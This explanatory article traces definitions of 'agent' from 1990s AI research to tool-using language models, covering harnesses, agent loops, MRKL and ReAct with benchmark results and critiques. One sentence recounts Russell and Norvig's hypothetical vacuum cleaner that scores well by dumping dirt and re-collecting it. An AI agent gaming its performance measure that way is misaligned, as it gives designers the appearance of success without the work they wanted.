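# What counts as an LLM agent: tool-using language models, classical autonomous agents and the steps left to people

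## What "agent" meant before language models, and what a tool-using model adds

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. An action may be a web search, an edit to a file or a command to the operating system. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and repair software, work this way, as does the open-source program OpenClaw.

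The word "agent" was used in computing long before large language models existed. AI researchers in the 1990s applied it to mobile robots, email-filtering programs and simulated creatures on a computer screen, but they disagreed about which programs counted as agents. Many of them thought an agent should keep running without supervision and pursue its own goals. Today's LLM agents only partly fit that older idea.

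### The classical agent

In ordinary English, an agent is either one who acts or one who acts in another's place, with permission. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the definitions of the time back to these two uses and quoted ten of them. Researchers at Apple defined an agent as persistent software with a single purpose, and an IBM white paper defined it as a program that works for a user with "some degree of independence or autonomy". Another author required action "in the real world", which excluded software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and they admitted that theirs had too.

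Their definition starts from the ordinary sense of an agent as one who acts. An autonomous agent is a system that is inside an environment and part of it, senses that environment, acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and by acting changes what it will sense later.

Because an agent is situated, its status depends on its surroundings. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark. The system must also sense and act on its own, without needing anyone else to supply its input or use its output. "Over time" means the system keeps going. Once started, a software agent typically runs until it stops itself, though a person can often shut it down.

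Software can satisfy the clause about an agenda by pursuing "goals designed in by some other agent", which Franklin and Graesser count as the software's own. In humans and animals, the agenda comes from drives that evolved. The last clause requires feedback, meaning that what the system does now must be able to affect what it senses next.

A thermostat and a bacterium both count as agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition. The thermostat has only one or two senses, a single action and almost no control structure, but it reads the temperature and switches the heating, which alters its next reading. Franklin and Graesser accepted both results as a risk of any definition.

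A payroll program does not qualify as an agent, for two reasons. First, although its input and output could loosely be called sensing and acting, this month's payslips do not normally affect what the program reads next month. Second, it lacks temporal continuity, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Temporal continuity comes up repeatedly with language models.

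Franklin and Graesser's spell checker example can fall on either side. A spell checker that a writer starts from a menu is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that monitors typing and corrects words as the writer types might well be. Both do the same job but run differently. They concluded that a task does not by itself make a program an agent, although one can specify a task so that only an agent could do it.

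They conceded that the resulting class was too large to be very useful, since it included thermostats, schoolteachers and computer viruses. They therefore defined narrower kinds of agent by adding properties such as learning, mobility or communication with other agents.

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, had gone about it differently a year earlier. They reported a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt, that "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. They did not think a single definition was essential, but feared that without some discussion "agent" would turn into a "noise" term. So they separated two usages. The weak notion of agency, which they considered fairly uncontroversial, has four properties:

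- autonomy: the system works without people or other programs stepping in directly, and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes there in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal, as well as responding to events.

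One of the imagined scenes that open their article shows what they meant by initiative. A digital assistant detects an email accepting its user's conference paper and starts consulting travel databases without being asked.

They also described a real design, the softbot (software robot) of Oren Etzioni and colleagues (1994), which worked inside the Unix operating system. It acted through typed commands such as *mv*, which moves a file, and sensed its environment through commands such as *ls*, which lists the files in a folder. A coding agent of 2026 uses the same commands for the same purposes. The interface between agent and computer is more than thirty years old, but the part that picks the command has changed.

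Wooldridge and Jennings's stronger notion keeps the four properties and adds concepts that people normally apply to one another. Researchers who used "agent" in this sense described or built their systems in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Wooldridge and Jennings sorted such attitudes into information attitudes (belief and knowledge), which concern how the world is, and pro-attitudes (desire, intention, obligation, commitment, choice), which guide action. An agent needs at least one of each, because it needs both a reason to act and information to act on.

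An obvious objection is that anything can be described as having beliefs and desires. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the AI researcher Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can be consistently described as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is useless because everyone understands the mechanism well enough without it. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore proposed a practical test, under which a system is an agent if its *simplest* consistent description requires beliefs and desires. Oddly, the verdict then depends partly on how much the observer knows about the machinery.

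The broadest definition comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Under that definition, a thing is an agent if one can regard it as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. For software, the sensors may be keystrokes, file contents and network packets. An agent function fully describes the agent's behaviour by assigning an action to every possible history of perceptions. Franklin and Graesser objected that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig don't really dispute this. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the concept as "a tool for analyzing systems",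 not as a strict division between agents and non-agents.

For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows fixed rules in an empty house is therefore hardly autonomous by their definition, though it is autonomous by Wooldridge and Jennings's.

Russell and Norvig say an agent's goals come from its designer, who picks a performance measure and may pick it badly. If their vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it collects, it can do very well by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its goal in a similar way. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it learns by trial and error to choose the actions that maximize the total.

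### Language models, tool calls and the harness

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) distinguish three generations of agent: symbolic agents that follow hand-written rules, reinforcement-learning agents that train at length on one kind of task, and agents whose actions are chosen by a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. Symbolic agents failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen, and reinforcement-learning agents needed large amounts of new data for each new task. A language model can often attempt a new task from a written description alone.

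*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a language model as an artificial neural network that has learned from vast quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Software turns the incoming text, called the prompt, into tokens. The model produces further tokens, and software turns those back into text. Models that also handle images work on the same principle, and neither kind can open a web page or save a file by itself.

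A conversation does not change the model either. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which had a "tell" operation that let a user add a fact to the database for the system to use in all later reasoning. Language models have no equivalent. If someone types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the claim for the rest of that session, but the next user's session starts without it. Changing the model itself takes further training, which is slow and expensive.

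Two additions let a text predictor act. One is the tool call, a structured piece of output that names an operation and supplies the details, such as a search and its search terms. The other is the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which carries out the operation and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

A small task shows the parts in motion. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* uses the question "What is the latest on the Mars rover?", which a model cannot answer from training data that ended months earlier. With a search tool, the work goes like this:

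1. The harness sends the model a single prompt that contains standing instructions, a description of the search tool and the user's question.
2. The model outputs a tool call that names the search tool and gives a query, such as "Mars rover news".
3. The harness detects the tool call, runs the search and collects the text of the results.
4. The harness sends the whole prompt again, with the tool call and the search results added at the end.
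5. The model outputs an answer in ordinary prose. Since this output contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the user and stops.

If the search results had been poor, the model could have produced a second tool call at step 5 with a better query, and the harness would have gone back to step 3, a cycle called the agent loop. In Anthropic's interface, every reply from the model carries a label giving the reason it ended, and the loop is a few lines of code that repeat as long as the label is "tool_use". Other labels mark a finished answer, a refusal or a reply that hit its length limit. Parts of the harness can run on different computers. For web searches, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, up to a fixed number of rounds, and the customer's program normally receives only the finished result.

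The model emits only text, so a tool call to delete a file deletes nothing until the harness acts on it. The harness can refuse the request or hold it for a person to review. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore place approval checkpoints in the harness. They define autonomy as the degree to which the agent can decide on and execute actions independently. Autonomy in this sense depends largely on how the program is configured, so the same model can have a good deal of it in one program and very little in another.

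Writers don't agree on which part of the system to call the "agent". Reid and colleagues use the word for the model, the harness and the "scaffold" together, with "scaffold" meaning the additional software that gives the model its tools and memory. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Bolin (2026) uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably for the software that surrounds the model, including the tools.

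For their purposes, Reid and colleagues count a system as an AI agent only if it has a loop, however many times it calls a language model. If a programmer writes code that always searches the web for the user's question and then always has the model summarise the first three results, the system is a workflow. The programmer fixed the order of the steps, or control flow, in advance, and the model fills in only one of them. In the Mars example, the model's output determined whether to search at all, what to search for and whether to search again. The popular short definition of an LLM agent, a model that runs tools in a loop, describes this arrangement, except that the harness runs the tools.

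In Bolin's example of a longer job, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the page that introduces the software. The model first calls a shell command that prints the current file. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop may repeat many times, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user without a tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place. Control then returns to the user, who in this example replies that something is missing from the diagram, and a new round begins.

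When an agent seems to remember earlier work, the model is reading a record kept by the harness. Codex treats each query as if it were the first, so it sends the entire history every time, and the prompt gets longer with each command. A model can handle only so many tokens at once, a limit known as the context window. When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

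Arunkumar and colleagues write the loop as mathematics. At step *t* the world is in some state Sₜ, and the cycle has five parts:

- Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ): the agent receives an observation, which covers only part of the state;
- Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁): its memory absorbs the observation, the previous step's reasoning Z and the feedback E from the previous action;
- Zₜ ~ P(Z | Mₜ, Oₜ): the model produces new reasoning;
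- Aₜ ~ π(A | Zₜ, Mₜ): the model produces an action, in light of that reasoning;
- Sₜ₊₁ = Env(Sₜ, Aₜ): the world changes, and the cycle starts again.

The sign ~ means that the model draws from a range of possible outputs with different probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Only the two lines that contain it describe what the language model does. The harness handles observation and memory, and in Codex the memory function μ mostly appends text. The scheme closely resembles Russell and Norvig's agent function, with the accumulated prompt as the history of perceptions.

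### How the new systems measure up to the old definitions

Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, a language model without a harness falls short in much the same way as the payroll program. It takes in text and produces text, and its output does not affect its next input unless someone feeds it back. The harness does this automatically. Once Codex has edited a file, the next command that prints the file shows the edit, which is the feedback the 1996 definition requires. The payroll program also fails to run continuously, and Codex meets that requirement only partly. It runs for as long as the model keeps issuing tool calls, then waits for someone to type. Franklin and Graesser gave no minimum running time, so their definition does not settle whether this is continuous enough.

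An LLM agent gets its goal from the user's message. This meets their requirement that an agent have an agenda if goals from outside count, as they did for the software of 1996. Whether LLM agents have goals in any fuller sense is still disputed.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), with Wooldridge as a co-author, apply his criteria to language models in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They judge the models to be reactive, because they adapt to changes in the prompt, and proactive, because training can get them to split a task into parts and work through these. They find social ability lacking, because developers train the models one at a time to answer users, and where several models work together, a script or a coordinating program usually determines which ones communicate. They argue from published literature and report no new experiment. Their judgement on pro-activeness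 seems generous, since splitting up an assigned task is less than the 1995 assistant did when it looked for flights unasked. Wooldridge (2026) still credits language models with giving "new life to our old dream" of machines that cooperate like a team of experts, in the abstract of a conference talk, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*.

The stronger notion fits LLM agents least well. Classical agents, as Bădică and colleagues describe them, ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a programmer had written out and that one could read in the program. An LLM agent's behaviour comes from a network that even its makers cannot easily inspect. By the light-switch argument, describing a system in terms of beliefs and wants is useful precisely when no simpler account of its mechanism is available. This helps to explain why people so readily describe these models that way, but it does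 not show that the models literally have beliefs and wants.

Tool-using language models also learn from reward, but during training, before anyone uses the product. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to reinforcement learning in which software checks whether the model has succeeded at a task, and this training improves how it plans and uses tools. When someone later uses the agent, it gets its task from the prompt.

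So two programs can both qualify as agents and still differ in nearly everything that matters to their users. Five questions help identify these differences.

1. *Who sets the goal?* A thermostat's owner chooses a temperature. In Codex the user types a request, and standing instructions from OpenAI and from the user's own settings files shape how the model goes about it.
2. *Who chooses the next step?* In a payroll program or a workflow the programmer chose long ago. In an agent loop the model chooses, one tool call at a time.
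3. *Who ends the run?* The model can do so by producing an answer with no tool call in it. The harness can do so by enforcing a limit, and a person can interrupt.
4. *What persists between runs?* The model stays as it was. Any continuity lies in the files that the agent has changed and in whatever history the harness has kept.
5. *Which steps need a person?* Codex's opening prompt tells the model when to ask for permission to run a shell command, and describes a sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files those commands can change. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere fall outside that sandbox and have to supply their own safeguards. The user can also change the approval setting halfway through a conversation, so the answer may be different at the end of a job from what it was at the start.

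## MRKL (2022): a router that sends questions to tools

In May 2022 AI21 Labs, an AI company in Tel Aviv, published *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which described an early design for letting a language model use a calculator, databases and other programs. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. AI21 was then testing its own version, Jurassic-X, with a few partners. Yoav Shoham, a co-author, had devised the light-switch example that Wooldridge and Jennings quoted, and he returned to the word "agent" in a 2025 essay.

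The design addresses four limits of the language models of the time, two of which concern missing information. A trained model has no access to facts that change, such as today's date or the exchange rate between the dollar and the Moroccan dirham. It also has no access to private data, such as a company's client list.

Language models also failed at some kinds of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21's own Jurassic-1 added two-digit numbers well but confidently gave nonsensical answers for four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues expected larger models to improve, but not to reach "the robustness of an HP calculator from the 1970s".

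The MRKL paper calls the fourth limit "model explosion". Fine-tuning, or further training on one task, makes a model better at that task but less versatile, and running a separate huge model for every task is impractical. Developers can train one model on a hundred tasks at once, but adding another task later damages what the model has already learned unless they retrain it on all the tasks.

### Experts, a router and a fallback

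A MRKL system combines a large language model with other modules. Karpas and colleagues call all the modules "experts". The neural experts are the general-purpose language model and smaller language models for particular tasks. The symbolic experts are ordinary programs, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a query to a database. A router, which is a specialised neural network, reads each input and sends it to the expert that can best respond. The expert's output either becomes the system's answer or goes to another expert.

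If no expert matches the input, the router sends it to the general-purpose model. Karpas and colleagues call this a "safe fallback", but it only ensures that the user gets some answer. If the router fails to recognise a question about today's exchange rate, for example, the question goes to a model without access to the current rate, so any figure it gives is unreliable.

MRKL uses separate modules to address model explosion. Engineers can add an expert without disturbing the others and need to retrain only the relatively small router. Users may also learn where an answer came from, as in the paper's example, "1+1=2 because the calculator said so".

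The question "How much is twenty seven plus thirteen?" would take this path:

1. The router reads the question and selects the calculator.
2. The router extracts the calculator's arguments, meaning its exact inputs: the numbers 27 and 13, and the operation, addition.
3. The calculator returns 40.
4. The system shows 40 to the user.

In the Mars rover example, the search results went back to the model, which could then search again. Here the result goes to the user, and the router makes no further choice.

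Jurassic-X handled general-knowledge questions differently, using a workflow with a fixed sequence of steps. *Neural Nets + Rules = Truer Text* describes one component that finds relevant Wikipedia articles and another that picks out useful passages, which Jurassic-1 then receives together with the question.

### Turning text into exact arguments

Step 2 is the hard one because a calculator needs numbers and an operation, while a neural expert accepts text as it stands. The numbers and operation are explicit in "3-1=?" and almost as clear in "How much is three minus 1". But people may write the same number as "twelve", "12" or "a dozen", and "I lost one ball" implies a subtraction without naming it. Karpas and colleagues therefore used a language model to work out which calculation the text describes, and a calculator to perform it.

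The MRKL paper tested this with J1-large, a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The training method, prompt-tuning, leaves those parameters unchanged and produces a short sequence of artificial tokens, ten in this case, that software places in front of every question. The questions came from templates such as "How much is {x} plus {y}?". Because the calculator did all the arithmetic, a wrong answer always meant that it had received the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

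The first experiment trained the system on only 40 pairs of one-digit numbers, then tested it on numbers of up to nine digits. The system got every addition right, and every multiplication except at six digits, where it scored 98%. GPT-3, which had no calculator, had scored 80.4%, 25.5% and 9.3% on three-, four- and five-digit addition, respectively.

Most of that gap comes from the calculator. GPT-3 had to work out the sum, while J1-large only had to copy two numbers and recognise the word "plus", and copying a nine-digit number is not much harder than copying a short one. A result in the paper's appendix supports this reading, as the system also scored 100% on addition at every length with ten worked examples in the prompt and no tuning.

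Tuning improved accuracy when questions spelled numbers out as words. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy on addition fell to 62% for four-digit numbers and to zero for nine-digit ones. A model tuned on number words stayed at 95% or above throughout.

But tuning on one way of writing numbers did not always carry over to the other. A model tuned on digits and tested on words scored 15.6%, while one tuned on words and tested on digits scored 98.7%. Karpas and colleagues link this to how the model represents numbers, since "58" and "fifty eight" become different tokens.

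Changes in wording caused similar trouble. After training on single operations, the system scored above 90% on eleven of sixteen combinations of two operations, but 1% on questions of the form "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" Engineers who wanted a reliable router therefore had to foresee how users might phrase a question and include those phrasings in the training data. The experiments also tested only how well the system extracted arguments. Karpas and colleagues left the choice between experts for a separate discussion, so the paper does not report how often the router chose correctly.

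### Arithmetic and tool calls since 2022

The GPT-3 scores are out of date. Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their arithmetic a lot. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with the maximum.

A year later, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave the leading models 220 long sums and products. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right, as well as every sum of up to 100 digits, and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The 2022 prediction has therefore failed for numbers that fit on a pocket calculator. A calculator is still more dependable for longer numbers, where the wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete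 and looked like correct ones.

Number words have also become much less of an obstacle. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models on the same multiplications in numerals and in words. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped to half at almost the same level of difficulty in both forms. It was doing the multiplication itself, which is harder than passing two numbers to a calculator.

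*Close enough?* (2026) points out that commercial models still often use tools for larger calculations. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually wrote a short script to do the addition. It still made some errors, either because it hadn't used the tool or had miscopied the result. Jurassic-X could avoid miscopying by sending the calculator's output straight to the user.

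Today a single model usually acts as both the router and the general-purpose expert, and it typically writes its tool calls in JSON, a text format for structured data. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests and counted an answer as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments. Scores with JSON ranged from 66.7% to 86.4%. Eleven models did as well or better when they wrote a Python script that made the calls.

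Filling in a tool's arguments was the hard step in 2022, and Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Getting the Parameters Right* that it remains a major challenge, while search or routing can often choose the tool. Only 2.1% of the failed calls they examined from seven leading models broke the required format. The others were well formed but contained wrong values. Their own test material comes from cloud networking and is much more demanding than extracting 27 and 13 from a sentence, because a model may have to find one identifier among dozens of fields in an earlier result and copy it into the right place in the next call.

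### Why a router is barely an agent

*What are agents?*, a page in Hugging Face's software documentation, ranks systems by how far a language model's output controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the output has no effect on which steps run. A router is one level up, because its output selects among branches a programmer has written. Above that, the model chooses a function and its arguments, and higher still it also decides whether to continue. Jurassic-X is slightly above a bare router because it also extracts the calculator's arguments, but it has no loop when it answers in a single step.

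By the older definitions, such a system hardly counts as an agent. Like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, it runs when someone calls it, produces an output and stops. The calculator's answer does not affect the router's next input. Jurassic-X apparently went further by letting users update a database in ordinary language, according to Plushcap (2022), a website that summarised AI21's announcement. The changed data might then affect the answer to a later question, but someone would still have to ask it.

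The router also does not keep track of a goal. It matches an input to an expert, and nothing in the published design checks whether the answer helped the user or tries a second expert if it did not. An LLM agent may also finish after one tool call, and its run then looks much the same from outside, but the agent's model receives the result and could have acted on it.

Routing in several steps brings the design closer to an agent. Plushcap gives the example of asking Jurassic-X which green-energy company's share price had risen most in the past month. The system gets data on the companies from Wikipedia, the dates from a calendar and the prices from a database. A calculator then finds the largest increase, and a language model phrases the answer. Later steps depend on earlier ones, because the system cannot look up prices until it has the companies and dates.

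Sending one expert's output to another provides feedback within a single question, but does not by itself put the model in charge of the control flow. If the order of the steps is fixed at the start, each result changes only the arguments of later calls, and the system is still close to a workflow. If the router reads each result before picking the next expert, the system has an agent loop. Karpas and colleagues allow one expert's output to go to another but do not explain how the router decides this. The makers of LangChain, a software library, later named a class MRKLChain after the design.

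### Who decides what in a MRKL system

The user sets the goal by asking a question. Engineers choose the experts beforehand, and that choice determines which questions the system can answer with more than the general model's knowledge.

The router chooses the next step, but engineers again play a large part. They wrote the templates, generated the training examples and decided how reliably arguments had to be extracted. The 15.6% score shows how much those decisions matter, since the same model did well on number words once its training data included them.

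A run ends when an expert's output becomes the system's answer. The router and the language models do not change between runs, so only changes to outside data, such as an updated database, carry over. The system gains new abilities when engineers add an expert and retrain the router.

MRKL can go from question to answer without a person, and Karpas and colleagues describe no approval prompt. A calculator hardly needs one, but if an expert module can write to a company's database, the engineers have to decide whether someone should confirm the change first.

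## ReAct (2022): reasoning and acting in one loop

Researchers at Princeton University and Google published ReAct later in 2022. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting". In ReAct, the language model reads each result before it chooses the next step. The MRKL paper did not specify whether its model did this. ReAct also adds short passages of written reasoning to the agent loop.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined two existing techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The model relies only on what it learned in training, so a fact it makes up in the first step can make all the later ones wrong. The other was using language models to issue commands to websites or robots, mostly without written reasoning about the overall goal. The closest predecessor, a robot-control system called Inner Monologue, did feed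 text about the robot's surroundings back to the model. Yao and colleagues considered its "monologue" too narrow because it covered only the state of the environment and what remained to be done.

### Thoughts as actions

At step *t*, an agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. Its context is everything that has happened so far:

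cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each action aₜ in context cₜ. Choosing the right action can be hard when working it out from the context takes several steps of inference.

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model might write. Yao and colleagues call an action from L a "thought". It changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It only adds to the context:

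cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

Here âₜ is the thought, which becomes part of the context the model uses to choose its next action. A thought can split a goal into parts, pick out the useful sentence in a long search result, keep track of progress or change a plan that has failed.

Since L has no limit, an agent that started from scratch could hardly learn which thoughts are worth writing. A language model has already learned a lot about which text plausibly follows which. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, without further training in their main experiments. They put between one and six worked examples in the prompt to show it what to do. In the examples for question answering, a thought comes before nearly every command. In those for longer tasks, thoughts are sparse, and the model decides when to write one.

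### One question, step by step

For question answering, the model could use three commands. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or a list of similar titles if no article has that name. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the "find" function in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer. Yao and colleagues kept the search tool weak so that the model would have to use reasoning to find the right page.

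One example in the ReAct paper is about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

1. A thought lays out a plan: find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation. The command *search[Colorado orogeny]* returns a general description.
2. A thought notes that the description leaves out the eastern sector. The command *lookup[eastern sector]* returns a sentence that places it in the High Plains.
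3. The command *search[High Plains]* returns a notice that the name refers to two different regions.
4. A thought picks the American region. The command *search[High Plains (United States)]* returns a passage saying that the land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The command *finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]* ends the run.

A program with a fixed sequence of searches would probably have gone wrong at step 3, because nobody could tell from the question that the name was ambiguous. But Yao and colleagues wrote this trace by hand, including the recovery, as one of six examples for PaLM to imitate.

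PaLM's own runs follow the same pattern. In one, it had to name the president under whom a US Navy admiral had served as ambassador to the United Kingdom. The admiral was identified only as a collaborator of the author David Chanoff. PaLM searched for Chanoff, then for Admiral William J. Crowe, and answered Bill Clinton.

### Results with PaLM-540B

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In Fever, the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information to decide. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the model must buy an item that meets a user's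 description.

The researchers made the comparison methods by removing parts of the same examples. The "actions only" prompt has no thoughts, and the "reasoning only" prompt has no commands or results. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Actions only | Reasoning only | ReAct | Systems trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 67.5 |
| Fever | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 89.5 |
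| ALFWorld (best trial) | 45 | – | 71 | 37 |
| WebShop | 30.1 | – | 40.0 | 29.1 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without access to Wikipedia. The best prompting result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, if it had not answered within seven steps, sampling 21 chains of thought and taking the most common answer. This voting method scored 33.4% by itself, so ReAct added less than two points. On Fever, the opposite order worked best, at 64.6%. The system voted first and used ReAct only when no answer won half the votes.

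To find out why runs failed, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs for each method. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. These errors included a fault specific to ReAct, in which the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and commands. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. In the remaining 29%, the answer was arguably right but did not match the reference, as when PaLM answered "Israeli" and the dataset had "Israel-American".

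The researchers attributed 56% of the failures of reasoning alone to invented facts, but none of ReAct's. Mistakes also lay behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of those from reasoning alone. In one example, PaLM was asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. It found a district of Venice called San Marco, recalled a 2013 film called *About Time*, and answered that San Marco was older, which happened to be true of the games.

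Thoughts made more difference in the household game. In one actions-only run, PaLM picked up a knife and tried to clean it without first going to the sink. The command had no effect, and the model repeated the same few commands until the run ended. With ReAct, PaLM wrote that it now had the knife and needed to go to the sink, and completed the task.

According to the paper's abstract, ReAct beat earlier trained systems on ALFWorld by 34 percentage points. This figure compares best trials. Yao and colleagues ran six versions of the prompt, and the best solved 71% of the 134 test games. The trained system, BUTLER, had learned by imitating 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, and the best of its eight trials reached 37%. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst trial reached 48%. Yao and colleagues note in a footnote that a fine-tuned GPT-2 did much better than BUTLER, but they left it out of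 the comparison because its developers had trained it on all the task types together.

Eight of the 34 points did not come from thoughts, because PaLM with actions only already beat BUTLER by that much. On WebShop, the actions-only prompt roughly matched the trained systems, so nearly all of ReAct's advantage came from adding thoughts. Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of the shopping tasks. They looked at more products and reworded their searches more often than the model did.

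### Correcting a run by editing a thought

Written thoughts also gave people a new way to step in. In one ALFWorld run, PaLM included a false statement in a thought and then failed the task. When a researcher deleted the statement, added some hints to a later thought and let the model continue from the edited text, it succeeded. The researcher had to edit only two thoughts, whereas taking over the game would have meant typing dozens of commands.

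Yao and colleagues suggested that such edits could change a model's "internal belief", which is more than the demonstration supports. The edit changed the context, and the model then issued different commands. They presented only one case and left systematic study to later work. Correcting a model this way also requires someone to notice the false sentence in time.

### Did the thoughts do the work?

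In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct's success in ALFWorld came mostly from the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks. In the original set-up, a model that had to clean something always saw two examples of cleaning. Verma and colleagues kept the game and the original code and changed only the examples.

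They made three kinds of change. To test whether thoughts needed to alternate with actions, they put all the thoughts in one passage at the start of each example. To test whether the content of the thoughts mattered, they replaced useful thoughts with a placebo, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. To test whether the examples had to resemble the task, they used examples of a different household task or replaced the names of objects with synonyms.

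An expanded version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added the actions-only comparison that the first had lacked. These are its main ALFWorld results, as percentages of games solved:

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
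| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

The last column is the strongest part of the critique, since every model failed almost every task. Part of the drop may have occurred because the standard prompt doesn't list the commands, so a model that has seen only examples of cooling has never seen the command for cleaning. But this can't explain the result of another of the critics' tests, in which GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the commands were the same. The choice of examples also mattered in *DICE* (2025), where a method that picks suitable examples as the task proceeds raised ReAct's success rate on ALFWorld from 57.5% to 67.9%.

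Both prompts used the same example tasks in 2022, so similarity does not explain why ReAct beat the actions-only prompt. The new comparison addresses that question directly. Scores were higher with thoughts for two models and lower for the other two. To save money, Bhambri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60 games each, and with so few games chance alone can shift a score by about 13 points in either direction. Only the drop in GPT-4's score with thoughts is clearly too large to be chance.

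The output format may account for some of the low scores. GPT-4o solved no games in any condition because it added explanations around its commands, which the game could not interpret. The critics chose not to write a more flexible parser for one model. An older GPT-3 model solved 78.4% of the games with ReAct in 2022, so GPT-4's 26.7% is unlikely to reflect only a weaker ability to plan.

Putting all the thoughts first does not remove the reasoning either. This order works in ALFWorld because only the agent changes the house, and Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that it would not work in a changing environment. They did not test HotpotQA or Fever, where a search can turn up something the agent could not have planned for, as in the High Plains example. They did test WebShop, but every method scored below 9%, too low to tell the methods apart. They had also drawn new shopping requests at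 random because they did not have the original ones.

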